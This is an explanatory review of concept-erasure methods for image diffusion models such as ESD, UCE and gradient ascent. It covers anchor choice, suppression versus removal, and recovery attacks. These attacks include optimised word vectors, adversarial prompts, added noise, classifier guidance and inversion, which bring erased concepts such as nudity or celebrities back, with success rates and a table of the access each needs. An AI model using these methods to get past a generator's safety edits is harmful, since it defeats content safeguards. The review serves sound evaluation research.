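They first used the empty prompt as the anchor. The edit against English springers reduced the springer's rate to zero and sharply reduced the rates for the other dogs. Most vehicles, instruments and buildings were hardly affected. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the original model already had trouble drawing and which got worse no matter which class was erased. Erasing one class could also harm a second class more than erasing the second harmed the first.

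They then erased one class from each group with seven different anchors:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts but also removed the target least effectively.
- A close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, gave the best preservation among the anchors that worked. This held in all five groups.
- A broader category, such as "dog", still harmed the target's relatives and removed some targets slightly less well.
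- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

The result for broader categories is awkward for concept ablation, where "cat" and "dog" seem the natural replacements for Grumpy Cat and Snoopy. Bui and colleagues found the same general pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1, although the unusually fragile classes there were bell cotes and projectors.

For closed-form edits, a formula in *SPEED* helps to explain why the anchor matters. Li and colleagues use it to estimate which concepts an edit will disturb most. Suppose that the edit has one target, with vector c, and an anchor with vector c*, and that it makes no attempt to preserve anything else. For another concept with vector x, the output of a cross-attention matrix then changes by

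change = (c · x) / (1 + ‖c‖²) × W_old(c* − c)

The fraction grows with the other concept's similarity to the target, so the damage is mostly to concepts similar to the target. The second factor is the difference between the original outputs for the anchor and the target, so an anchor closer to the target does less damage.

The toy matrix from the account of UCE, W_old = (3, 1), shows how much the choice of anchor affects a related concept. The target is again (1, 0) and the related concept is (0.8, 0.6), so the original matrix gives 3 for both. With the distant anchor (0, 1), whose output is 1, the related concept's output changes by 0.8/2 × (1 − 3) = −0.8. With the closer anchor (0.6, 0.8), whose output is 2.6, it changes by only −0.16.

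The formula fits the results for synonyms and close relatives, but it describes a single matrix, while Bui and colleagues trained the model's noise predictions. It also doesn't explain why "dog" does more damage than "Clumber spaniel", unless the model's response to "dog" is further from its response to "English springer".

Choosing a suitable relative by hand is impractical for a long list of targets, so Bui and colleagues automated the choice. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, starts with the 100 concepts whose text vectors are closest to the target's and searches for a weighted mixture of a few of them. The search looks for the anchor that makes this sum as large as possible:

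‖new e(target) − e(anchor)‖² + λ‖new e(anchor) − e(anchor)‖²

Training the model then minimizes the same sum, and this step alternates with choosing the anchor. The first term is large when the anchor differs from the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit is already disturbing the anchor, a sign that the anchor is closely related to the target. Training on such an anchor redirects the target and repairs the concept most at risk of damage from the edit.

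Bui and colleagues tested the method by erasing five of ten ImageNet classes at once. For pictures of the other five classes, the classifier still ranked the correct class in its top five 95.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the original model, 66.5% after concept ablation and 49.5% after UCE. Erasure was slightly weaker than with UCE, as the erased classes stayed out of the top five in 95.7% of pictures, compared with 100% for UCE.

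### Why do some substitutes look like cartoons?

People who use edited models sometimes describe the substitutes as generic or cartoon-like, but it is hard to tell from this how common the cartoon-like ones are. Fuchi and Takagi describe their substitutes without counting how many look drawn. The standard scores don't measure this either, because a detector that identifies only Snoopy gives the same result for a photographed dog and a drawn one.

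Many of the substitutes are generic because of the anchors designers chose. If the anchor for R2D2 is "robot", the edited model should produce an ordinary robot. An anchor such as "Disney" or "Peanuts" might also make the substitute look like a drawing, but "dog" and "robot" don't do this by themselves.

An automatic search for an anchor, the concept that replaces the removed one, can select drawings without anyone intending it. When Bui and colleagues used their method to remove nudity, the anchors it found during the search included "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy". All three are closely related to nudity in the text encoder but less closely to the most sensitive body parts. While "Drawing" is the anchor, training pulls the model's response to "nudity" towards drawings. This can't explain cartoon-like pictures from ESD, which has no anchor.

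Another explanation is that many of the test concepts are already cartoons. Li and colleagues test their method on Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, and check whether it damages images of Pikachu and Hello Kitty. A cartoon character's closest neighbours probably include other cartoon characters, so an edit that moves the name only a short distance may well end up at another drawing.

The prompts may also contribute to the drawn look. Fuchi and Takagi asked for a "drawing" of Mickey Mouse, "graffiti" of several characters and Snoopy "in cyberpunk style". Vysotskyi and colleagues trained with prompts such as "A cat painting a self-portrait in a studio", for which the original model might well generate an illustration. If the edit removes only the character, the rest of the prompt may still make the result look drawn.

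If a removed concept's neighbours mostly determine what replaces it, targets that usually appear in photographs should have photographic substitutes. Fuchi and Takagi's examples of towers and fruit are consistent with this. Their result for Monet under ESD-x isn't, because the edited model produced photorealistic images, while Monet's neighbours are presumably other painters. The explanation therefore fits ESD less well than it fits edits that only slightly shift a name. A fair test would use plain prompts such as "a photo of" for both cartoon characters and real objects, and count the drawn images before and after the edit.

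A more speculative explanation is that the edit disturbs classifier-free guidance. In *Null-text Guidance in Diffusion Models is Secretly a Cartoon-style Creator*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) turned a model's pictures into cartoons without training by disturbing only the prediction made without text. One of their methods computes that prediction from a noisier version of the picture than the one used for the prediction with text.

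Small disturbances matter because the guidance formula can amplify them. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the formula multiplies the prediction without text by −6.5, so any error in that prediction becomes 6.5 times as large and changes sign. In the earlier one-number example, an edit that raises only e(no text), from 0.2 to 0.25, lowers the guided prediction from 2.45 to 2.125.

Parameter edits can cause shifts like this, since both predictions use the same weights. But Zhao and colleagues worked with unedited models, so applying their result to concept erasure is an inference. They also introduced a particular mismatch between two noise levels, and changing the weights may disturb the prediction in a different way that doesn't produce cartoons.

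There is also some evidence against this explanation. Every guided step uses the prediction without text, whatever the prompt, so disturbing it should make ordinary pictures look like cartoons too and raise their FID against real photographs. In Fuchi and Takagi's tests on everyday captions, FID was 13.9 for the original model, 13.5 after the edit to remove the Eiffel Tower and 13.9 after the edit to remove Monet. Bui and colleagues report that erasing five classes at once raised FID from 16.1 to 17.9 with ESD and to 19.1 with UCE. Those increases are consistent with a slight flattening, but are probably too small for a general shift to cartoons.

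*SPEED* offers a more direct test. Its edit changes only the denoiser's cross-attention layers and keeps their outputs for the empty prompt exactly the same, so e(no text) should not change for any half-finished picture. If the images that replace Snoopy still look like drawings after this edit, even with plain photographic prompts, a change in the no-text prediction can't be the reason.

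## Does a loosely related image show that the knowledge is gone?

A loosely related image doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can produce substitutes with all of its knowledge intact.

*Forget Vectors at Play* (2024) describes a method that stops a model from producing a concept without changing any of its weights. The method adds a fixed set of numbers, the forget vector, to the denoiser's inputs at every step. One experiment used a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. For each of five classes, including cats and trucks, a classifier recognised the class in at least 99% of the original model's pictures, but in no more than 0.8% with the vector in place. Picture quality stayed about the same. The vector has 3,200 numbers, while the model has 35.7 million weights. Because those weights are unchanged, leaving out the vector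 restores the original model.

### Suppression and removal

An edit achieves suppression if the target rarely appears for a stated set of ordinary prompts:

P(target | prompt) ≤ δ, for every prompt in the set

Here P is the probability that the picture shows the target, and δ is a small tolerance. With δ at 1%, the forget vector suppresses all five classes. Removal concerns every input the model can take, including word vectors that match no real word, half-finished pictures and unusual starting noise.

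Taken literally, removal is impossible. Even a denoiser that had never seen Snoopy would finish a picture of Snoopy if someone gave it one that was almost free of noise. A fairer test gives the same input to the edited model and to a retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the target:

P_edited(target | input) ≤ P_reference(target | input) + δ, for every input

Nobody can check every input, so experiments can refute removal but never fully prove it.

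*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) also uses the terms "removal" and "suppression", applying them to machine unlearning in general, but it defines removal by the training data. A developer removes something by training a new model without it, regardless of what that model can then draw. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues warn that removing something this way doesn't guarantee that the model won't generate it, and that suppressing it in the model's outputs is no replacement for removing it.

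### What a model draws if it never learned the concept

Training a large image generator from scratch for every target would take far too much compute, so some comparisons use small models. *SalUn* (2023) and *PruneForget* (2026) compare edited diffusion models with ones trained on CIFAR-10 without one class. In the *SalUn* experiments, a classifier found the missing class in none of the retrained model's pictures. The retrained model's FID was 11.69, and the model edited with *SalUn*'s own method scored 11.21. ESD also removed the class completely by the classifier's count, but *SalUn* suggests that this may be partly because ESD's pictures for that class were so poor. Neither the classifier's count nor FID shows whether two models draw the same thing in place of the missing class.

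*On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) retrains image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one class left out and tests them on pictures of that class. The classifiers assign these pictures to a few similar classes. A model with no knowledge of a concept can therefore still give related answers, at least when the task is to classify images rather than generate them.

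Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, made a similar comparison for text-to-image models. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of pictures of single objects in 50 artistic styles. They trained their reference models in the same way but left out the Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh styles. When prompted for Van Gogh, the reference models drew a wrong style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, but they drew it consistently, even across models trained with different random seeds. Models edited with ESD or EDiff, another fine-tuning method, drew pictures with inconsistent styles or no particular style.

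Language models trained without a fictional author's biography behaved much like the references. They favoured the same few guesses about the profession of the author's father, such as dermatologist or photographer, whatever the random seed.

To measure how far an edited model is from a reference, Cho and colleagues introduced a score called FADE, which adds two averages:

FADE = average of log(p_reference / p_edited) over the reference's pictures + average of log(p_edited / p_reference) over the edited model's pictures

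Each p is the probability a model gives a picture for the same prompt, so the score is zero if the two models behave identically. Diffusion models don't provide these probabilities directly, so the calculation uses their errors in predicting noise, with a lower error counting as a higher probability.

| Model compared with the reference | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reference, different seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
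| Unedited model | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |
| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

All four edits moved the model further from the reference, even though a classifier found the erased style in at most 2% of the pictures after ESD or EDiff.

A high FADE score doesn't show that the model retains Van Gogh's style, because a model that had lost it completely would also score high if it drew plain photographs. But the result is evidence against attributing ESD's neutral pictures to a simple lack of knowledge. Cho and colleagues add that these pictures can reveal that the model was edited, because a model never trained on Van Gogh's work would still draw in some style.

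Their references are imperfect too. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned Van Gogh's style before they fine-tuned it, so the blue and the wavy backgrounds could be traces of his paintings. All the references also started from the same network, so their agreement is less surprising.

### When the reference can draw the target

A model trained from scratch may still learn the target if the data contains it in some other form. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. The data has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs of the kind people take at Disney World, and the model can draw Mickey. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) got recognisable pictures of SpongeBob from CommonCanvas-XL-C,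 a model in the same family.

Anyone who builds a reference therefore has to decide what counts as the target. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing official pictures of Spider-Man would leave pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, or the colours red and blue would take out far more than anyone intended. Lu and colleagues similarly ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's.

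Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the retrained model as a standard and set limits on outputs instead. For example, a developer might certify that at most 5% of a system's outputs infringe copyright. Any mechanism that meets the limit would be acceptable, including a filter. They also show why comparing weights wouldn't be enough. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the weights changed by at most 2% overall, but the top answer changed for 34% of the test pictures.

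Limits on outputs make sense for a company that controls how people use its model. But meeting them shows only that the model suppresses the concept, and a model with a forget vector could meet them. The guarantee also depends on real inputs resembling the test inputs. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that they may not when someone deliberately probes for the forgotten material, which anyone who has downloaded the model can do.

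### The smallest change that excludes the target

In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) define the ideal edit as the one that makes the target rare while changing the original model's behaviour least. This definition doesn't require a retrained model.

For a prompt y, let p(x|y) be the probability that the original model draws picture x. Let E(x) measure how strongly the picture shows the target, with zero for pictures that don't show it. The ideal is the distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, subject to a limit on the average of E:

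p*(x|y) = p(x|y) × exp(−βE(x)) / Z(y)

A stricter limit requires a larger β. Z(y) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The exponential appears because the divergence contains a logarithm, so log(p*/p) equals −βE(x) plus a constant at the minimum. The exponential is 1 for pictures without the target, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor.

In this invented example, the first column of numbers shows the mix of pictures produced by a prompt that names Snoopy. The next column shows the mix after an edit for which exp(−βE) is 1/100 for pictures of Snoopy, and the last column shows the mix when those pictures are completely excluded.

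| Picture | Original model | Factor of 1/100 | Snoopy excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 80% | 4% | 0% |
| Other cartoon dogs | 12% | 58% | 60% |
| Real dogs | 5% | 24% | 25% |
| Empty scenes | 3% | 14% | 15% |

With Snoopy excluded, the divergence from the original is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6. An edit that always drew real dogs would have a divergence of at least ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, so by this standard it would change the model more than necessary. The ideal edit would mostly draw cartoon dogs, so a related cartoon in Snoopy's place doesn't show that the edit failed.

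The mix of pictures in the last column is not evidence of removal either, because a filter could produce the same mix. Suppose a program leaves the original model unchanged, checks each finished picture, and starts again from new noise whenever it finds Snoopy. It would need five attempts per picture on average and would produce that mix, but the model would retain all its knowledge of Snoopy.

This ideal can also differ from what a retrained reference would draw. The original model in the example draws other cartoon dogs for "Snoopy" presumably because it has learned what kind of character Snoopy is. A denoiser trained without Snoopy could get this information only from the text encoder. CLIP's encoder may well provide it, since it was trained separately.

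George and colleagues use CLIP to calculate E when they edit real models. In their tests on Pikachu, they set E to zero for pictures whose similarity to the name was below 0.22 and made it rise steeply above that. The edited model passed 76% of checks on related concepts with this threshold and only 8% without it.

In their tests on artistic styles, the average FADE score was 130, compared with 138 for UCE and 254 for ESD-u. A score of 130 is still far above the scores between pairs of references, which were below 2. It is even above the 84 to 108 that Cho and colleagues measured for unedited models, though the two studies tested different sets of styles.

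### What avoidance and destruction predict

Lu and colleagues use the substitutes to work out what an edit has done to the model. Bayes' rule makes their two accounts easier to compare, because it splits the model's response to a name into two factors:

p(picture | name) ∝ p(picture) × p(name | picture)

The first factor is how probable the picture is without a prompt. The second, which avoidance changes, is how well the name fits the picture.

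Destruction lowers the first factor, p(picture), for pictures of the target and leaves the second unchanged. If an edit multiplied p(picture) by exp(−βE), the edited model's output for every name would follow the ideal distribution in *TILDE*. In the published version of their paper, Lu and colleagues describe destruction as lowering the target's unconditional likelihood, "potentially removing it entirely", so destruction in their sense can be partial.

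The two accounts predict different substitutes. After destruction, the substitutes should be related to the target and much the same each time, because the name still guides the model towards the target. After avoidance, the substitutes should vary, because the name no longer guides the model towards anything in particular.

To test this, Lu and colleagues applied gradient ascent, task vectors, ESD-x and ESD-u at increasing strengths. At each strength, they prompted the model with each concept's name and generated 25 pictures. They averaged the pictures' CLIP vectors and measured how far this average had moved from the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength, and the pictures often settled on one consistent substitute. With both versions of ESD, the distance grew more slowly as the strength increased, and the substitutes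 varied more. On their project page, they also report that Van Gogh's style disappeared gradually with gradient ascent and task vectors, and more abruptly with ESD.

They warn that this sign can fail, because avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. In concept ablation, for example, a successful edit reliably produces the anchor, regardless of how much knowledge of the target remains in the model.

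The distances are also hard to interpret, because they may depend more on the training objectives than on what the model has forgotten. ESD trains the model towards a fixed prediction, so its effect should level off as the model gets close to it. Gradient ascent has no fixed target, and a task vector, by design, changes the weights in proportion to the edit's strength.

The varied substitutes fit what Cho and colleagues saw when they compared ESD with their references, so avoidance is the more likely explanation for ESD. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing edits work by avoidance, but they base this mainly on recovery tests.

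### Which observations could settle it?

A researcher could test the two accounts by adding noise to real pictures of the target, having the edited model predict the noise with an empty prompt, and comparing its error with those of the original model and a retrained reference. If the error is as low as the original model's, the pictures are about as probable under the edited model as under the original, which would rule out destruction. A high error would be harder to interpret, because the weights might still contain most of what the model needs to draw the target.

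Other tests are useful only if a model that never learned the target fails them. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) describe a model that can be used to check this, Blank Canvas Diffusion, which they trained from scratch on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. A manual check of 10,000 of these photographs found 71 containing some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and no paintings. Because CLIP might carry visual knowledge of art, they used BERT, a text encoder never trained on pictures.

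Fine-tuning, at least in its simple form, fails as a test of hidden knowledge. Ren and colleagues taught Blank Canvas Diffusion to imitate 17 artists by training a small add-on for each one on 9 to 50 paintings. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name. An edited model that picks up a style from a few paintings may therefore be learning it from scratch. To show that the model had kept something, a researcher would have to show that it learns the style faster, or from fewer pictures, than a comparable model that never knew it.

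Searching for an input that brings the concept back is a better test. Textual inversion searches for a word vector that makes the model reproduce a set of example pictures, without changing the model's weights. When Ren and colleagues ran it with Van Gogh's paintings, it brought out his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in Blank Canvas Diffusion, which had never seen that style. They tried only one artist, but the result suggests that a word vector alone can't teach a model a new style. If the same search succeeds on an edited model, that is good evidence that the edit only hid the style. A failed search is weaker evidence of removal, because a better search or a different kind of input might still succeed.

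## Can the concept return without any change to the weights?

The concept can return without any change to the weights after most of the common edits. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) provided the first broad evidence in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They used learned word vectors to bypass all seven methods they tested, raising the average detection rate for ten objects from 0.2% to 60.1% after ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% after UCE.

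An edit that resists this search may still fail on other kinds of input. Lu and colleagues therefore ran several kinds of recovery tests on seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. None of the tests changes the edited model's weights.

### How often the target came back

The table shows how often a classifier detected the target. For the "word vector" column, Lu and colleagues replaced the target's name with a vector found by textual inversion. For the next two columns, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. For the last column, they added extra noise after every step.

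| Edit | Name only | Word vector | Half-finished picture, 5 steps | Half-finished picture, 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
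| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

With the name alone, all seven edits look successful, and UCE and gradient ascent differ by no more than four points. In the table's other columns, they differ by up to 70 points. The reported standard deviations are all below four points, so chance doesn't explain gaps that large.

An edit can also do well on one test and badly on another. STEREO is trained to resist optimised word vectors and does so, but the target returns in 21.2% of pictures when the original model does the first 10 steps. Task vectors resist word vectors about as well as STEREO and half-finished pictures much better, but they do worse with added noise. RECE shows most clearly why a single test is not enough. Lu and colleagues also searched for adversarial prompts, meaning text that makes the edited model draw the target, and these worked on RECE only 7.2% of the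 time. RECE would count as a strong edit on that test alone, but an optimised word vector brings the target back 58.2% of the time.

Even gradient ascent isn't completely immune. Adversarial prompts brought the target back in 6.5% of its pictures, compared with 3.7% for STEREO.

Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 updates, a fifth of the number that Gandikota and colleagues used, so their version may be weaker than the standard one. The shorter training probably doesn't explain why it failed, because Pham and colleagues report 60.1% for ESD using edits made with the original training scripts. The preprint is also inconsistent about what the averages cover. One part of its appendix says that the classification results leave out the three styles, and another describes rates across all 13 concepts.

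### Does the word vector bring the concept with it?

Textual inversion uses pictures of the target, so the vector it finds might carry information from those pictures into a model that had lost the concept. In that case, a rate of 71.2% would reflect the search more than any knowledge left in the model.

The controls suggest otherwise. The same kind of search didn't produce Van Gogh's style in Blank Canvas Diffusion, the model trained almost entirely without art. Pham and colleagues ran two further checks. In the first, textual inversion worked much worse for concepts probably missing from Stable Diffusion's training data. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, one with every digit and one with a digit left out, and the search again did much worse on the missing digit. The digit models are the better control because they differ only in whether the training data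 included the concept. However, drawing a digit is far simpler than drawing a church.

UCE's high rate also makes sense. UCE rewrites only a few matrices, so a vector that gets past them reaches layers that can still generate the target exactly as before. The same search succeeds less than half as often against ESD-u, which changes those other layers instead.

A low rate is harder to interpret. Gradient ascent's 0.6% may mean that the concept is gone, or that the search works poorly on a model that now draws many things badly.

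### Does the half-finished picture give the answer away?

A latent that has been through 5 of 50 denoising steps still looks like noise to a person, but it may already contain the target's rough shape. The original model ran those steps with the target's name in the prompt, and early steps tend to settle a picture's large shapes. A denoiser never trained on churches might therefore turn a church-shaped blur into a building that the classifier labels a church.

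The natural control would be to give the same half-finished pictures to a retrained reference, but Lu and colleagues had no such model. Comparing the edits is a partial substitute. The same procedure gives 42.7% with UCE and 1.1% with gradient ascent, so the half-finished picture can't explain the UCE result by itself. But the gradient-ascent model might spoil a half-finished picture of anything, which would undermine this comparison.

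The 5-step results are better evidence than the 10-step ones because the original model has contributed less. UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE all exceed 30% after 5 steps, compared with 78.0% when the original model generates the whole picture. STEREO's 21.2% after 10 steps is more doubtful. Its rate after 5 steps is only 3.2%, so most of its apparent recovery depends on five more steps by the original model, which can still generate the target.

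Lu and colleagues reasonably conclude that models with the weaker edits still encode the concept and guide only weakly away from it. The prompt in this test still contains the target's name, so the edit still steers the picture away from the target. This steering is enough when generation starts from pure noise, but often too weak once a picture is partly formed.

### Filling in a missing square

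Another test, inpainting, hides a square in the middle of a picture of the target and has the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the target in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures, depending on the edit, compared with 77.7% for the original model. By this measure, even gradient ascent appeared to have erased little.

But the classifier looked at the whole picture, and the hidden square covers only about 19% of it. A garbage truck with a square missing from its side is still fairly easy to recognize. Lu and colleagues describe STEREO and gradient ascent as painting little or nothing meaningful in the square, yet those edits score 63.8% and 61.7%. Most of the rate must come from the part the model didn't draw. Scoring the same pictures with the square left blank would show how much.

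CLIP scores calculated for the square alone are more useful. The original model scores 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and STEREO 22.7. Task vectors look weaker here than they did against optimised words, and the model edited with them painted a recognisable centre for *Starry Night*. But continuing the swirls at the edge of a hole takes less knowledge of Van Gogh than painting in his style from scratch.

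### How much of the noise result is luck?

The test with added noise needs no optimisation and no image of the target. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt determine the image, so an edit only has to steer the process away from the target along that one path. Adding random noise at every step changes the path, and the new path may reach a point from which the denoiser still produces the target.

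Lu and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument that the chance of recovery is greater than zero. They assume that the edited denoiser retains some signal of the target, so their argument explains how noise could bring the concept back but can't show that the concept is still there. A chance greater than zero is also a very weak result, since random noise gives almost any picture some tiny probability.

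The way they scored the test raises a bigger problem. For each prompt they generated 24 pictures with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the target. If each try has probability q of showing the target, and the tries are independent, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)²⁴

UCE's rate with the name alone is 4.4%. If every prompt had that chance, the best of 24 ordinary pictures would show the target 66% of the time, three times the 21.9% that Lu and colleagues measured with added noise. The real gain would be smaller, because the successes probably cluster in a few concepts and extra tries on the others would add little. Still, picking the best of 24 could by itself explain UCE's rise. Only two edits have measured rates above the ones calculated this way, ESD-u (27.7% measured, 21% calculated) and STEREO (1.1% measured, zero calculated),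 and small errors in their starting rates would explain both differences.

A comparison in the appendix is more convincing. Lu and colleagues ran three of the edits with two standard samplers that add fresh randomness at each step, without raising the noise above its usual level. The target appeared in 17% to 18% of pictures for UCE, about 20% for ESD-x and 13% to 14% for ESD-u. Lu and colleagues don't say whether these figures also come from picking the best of several pictures. If the figures involve no such selection, ordinary randomness accounts for most of UCE's 21.9% without any special input, and a published detection rate depends partly on which sampler the researcher used.

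### Steering with a classifier

The published version of the paper adds a test that Lu and colleagues call classifier guidance. A small, separate classifier, trained on noisy latents, estimates how likely the half-finished picture is to show the target. The edited model still does the denoising, but at each step the program also shifts the latent in the direction that raises this estimate.

Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers, lists the rates Lu and colleagues found for six of the edits, with the classifier alone and with the classifier plus added noise.

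| Edit | Classifier | Classifier and added noise |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vector | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both the optimised word vector and the classifier, UCE and ESD-x come close to the original model's 78%. The result for task vectors is more surprising. The word vector recovered the target in only 6.2% of their pictures, but the classifier recovered it in 30.2%. This counts against the idea that the edit destroys the concept. It is consistent with the edit making pictures of the target unlikely while leaving the model able to draw them when it is repeatedly steered towards the target.

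However, the classifier has learned what the target looks like, so some of the target's features may come from the classifier rather than the denoiser. The steering might also produce patterns that an image classifier labels as the target but that don't look right to a person. The gradient ascent model again provides some reassurance, because the same steering produces the target from it only about 4% of the time. Still, this test uses more outside information about the target than a word vector does, so it would be worth running the same controls with missing concepts.

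### Could starting noise reproduce any picture?

Another group of tests uses inversion, which works backwards from a picture of the target to search for starting noise from which the edited model will redraw it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) applied inversion to nine edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and a fish called the tench. They reasoned that if a model has forgotten churches, no likely starting noise should lead to a good picture of one.

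*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) found, for every edit and concept it tested, starting noise that the edited model turns into a copy of an image of the erased concept. It measured the quality of the copies by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which is higher for a closer match. For churches, the supplement reports 28.76 dB after the ESD edit and 28.71 dB with no edit, and a detector found the church in 96% of the copies in both cases. Across all the edits and concepts, the average quality stays within half a decibel of the unedited model's.

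Scores this similar could mean that the edits barely affected the model's ability to draw the target, or that any working denoiser would pass the test, regardless of which concepts it has learned. The starting noise has room to store the whole picture because it contains 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished picture's latent, compared with only 768 in one of this model's word vectors.

Suppose a denoiser had learned nothing and always predicted zero noise. Each step of a deterministic sampler would then only rescale the latent, so starting from the picture's latent with its values scaled down would reproduce the picture. Reproducing a picture therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model retains the concept. The argument also depends on the starting noise being likely.

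For a latent z with k = 16,384 numbers, the measure of unlikelihood is

−log p(z) = (k/2) log(2π) + ½‖z‖²

The shrunken copy would fail this check because its numbers are far too small for random noise. But the formula depends only on the overall size of the numbers, not their arrangement, so noise with a faint church hidden in it would pass if its numbers had the right overall size.

The starting noise that inversion finds isn't typical of random noise even by this measure. Random noise scores about 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91. In an example from Rusanovsky and colleagues, for a model edited to remove nudity, the starting noise averages 24,400 for nude pictures and 24,900 for everyday photographs, roughly 12 and 18 standard deviations away. A user who draws starting noise at random would practically never draw either kind. "Likely" in this paper means about as likely as the starting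 noise for an ordinary photograph.

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran two controls, which show that inversion can't make an edited model reproduce every arrangement of pixels equally well. In one, they cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them, and the model's copy reached only 15 dB. In the other, they used a picture generated from extremely unlikely noise, and the copy reached 19.64 dB. But neither picture looks like anything in the training data, so the model might still be able to reproduce any natural-looking picture, including one of something it had never learned.

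A stronger control would be to run the same test on a model that never had the concept, for example by giving Blank Canvas Diffusion a painting. Including an edit that resists other recovery tests would also help. The nine edits don't include gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO, so there is no example of the test detecting a loss. The experiment shows that the edits don't stop a model from redrawing a picture somebody already has, which is a much weaker result than showing that the model remembers the concept.

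For a single picture of a garbage truck, Rusanovsky and colleagues found 1,000 well-separated sets of starting noise from which a model edited with ESD could redraw it. They suspect there are more, so trying to block them one at a time would be hopeless. They also tested FLUX with an adapted version of UCE, but that test adds little because other researchers had already found this version ineffective at erasing concepts.

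### Rebuilding an input picture

Many companies now let users upload a picture and describe a change to it. In *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, Das, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edited model would remove the target concept from an uploaded picture. They tried UCE, MACE and Moderator, an edit based on task vectors, on nine targets: nudity, Grumpy Cat, R2D2 and six celebrities. They generated 50 pictures of each target with SDXL, then had the edited model reconstruct them with an empty prompt.

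The edited models reconstructed the target about as well as the unedited model, and sometimes better. For Brad Pitt, the pixel error was 100 with no edit and 69 with each of the three edits. A specialised detector still recognised the celebrities more than 80% of the time. The pixel error rose substantially only with Moderator for Angelina Jolie and UCE for Taylor Swift, and in both cases the faces still looked nearly identical.

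Das and colleagues suggest that the edits depend too much on text. UCE and MACE change the layers through which the prompt influences the image, so those changes have little effect when the prompt is empty. This explanation is plausible, and it matters to anyone who runs an image-editing service, because an edit that blocks a concept in typed requests may not block it when a user uploads a picture.

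The result is weak evidence about what knowledge the model contains. The method stores separate noise for every step, chosen so that the denoiser's prediction plus the stored noise gives the next version of the input picture. If an edited denoiser predicts badly, the stored noise makes up the difference. In principle, a denoiser never trained on pictures of Brad Pitt could therefore reconstruct one too. The errors partly fit this explanation. For Brad Pitt, they are nearly the same under three quite different edits (69.39, 69.33 and 69.33), but the explanation doesn't account for why the unedited model did worse.

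Das and colleagues hold that a model that has truly erased a concept should never produce it. Even a retrained reference model couldn't meet that standard. A fairer test would start from a picture that only hints at the concept.

### Who could run these tests?

The tests also differ in how much access they require, which matters for judging the practical risk.

| Input | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
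| The target's name | A prompt box |
| Adversarial prompt | The weights for the search, though a prompt box may be enough to use the result |
| Optimised word vector | The weights, pictures of the target, and a way to enter a vector in place of a word |
| Half-finished picture | The original model, and a way to pass its latent to the edited model |
| Picture with a missing square | A tool that fills in part of an uploaded picture |
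| Added noise | Control over the denoising steps |
| Classifier guidance | Control over the denoising steps, and a classifier trained on latents |
| Starting noise for a given picture | The weights and the picture |
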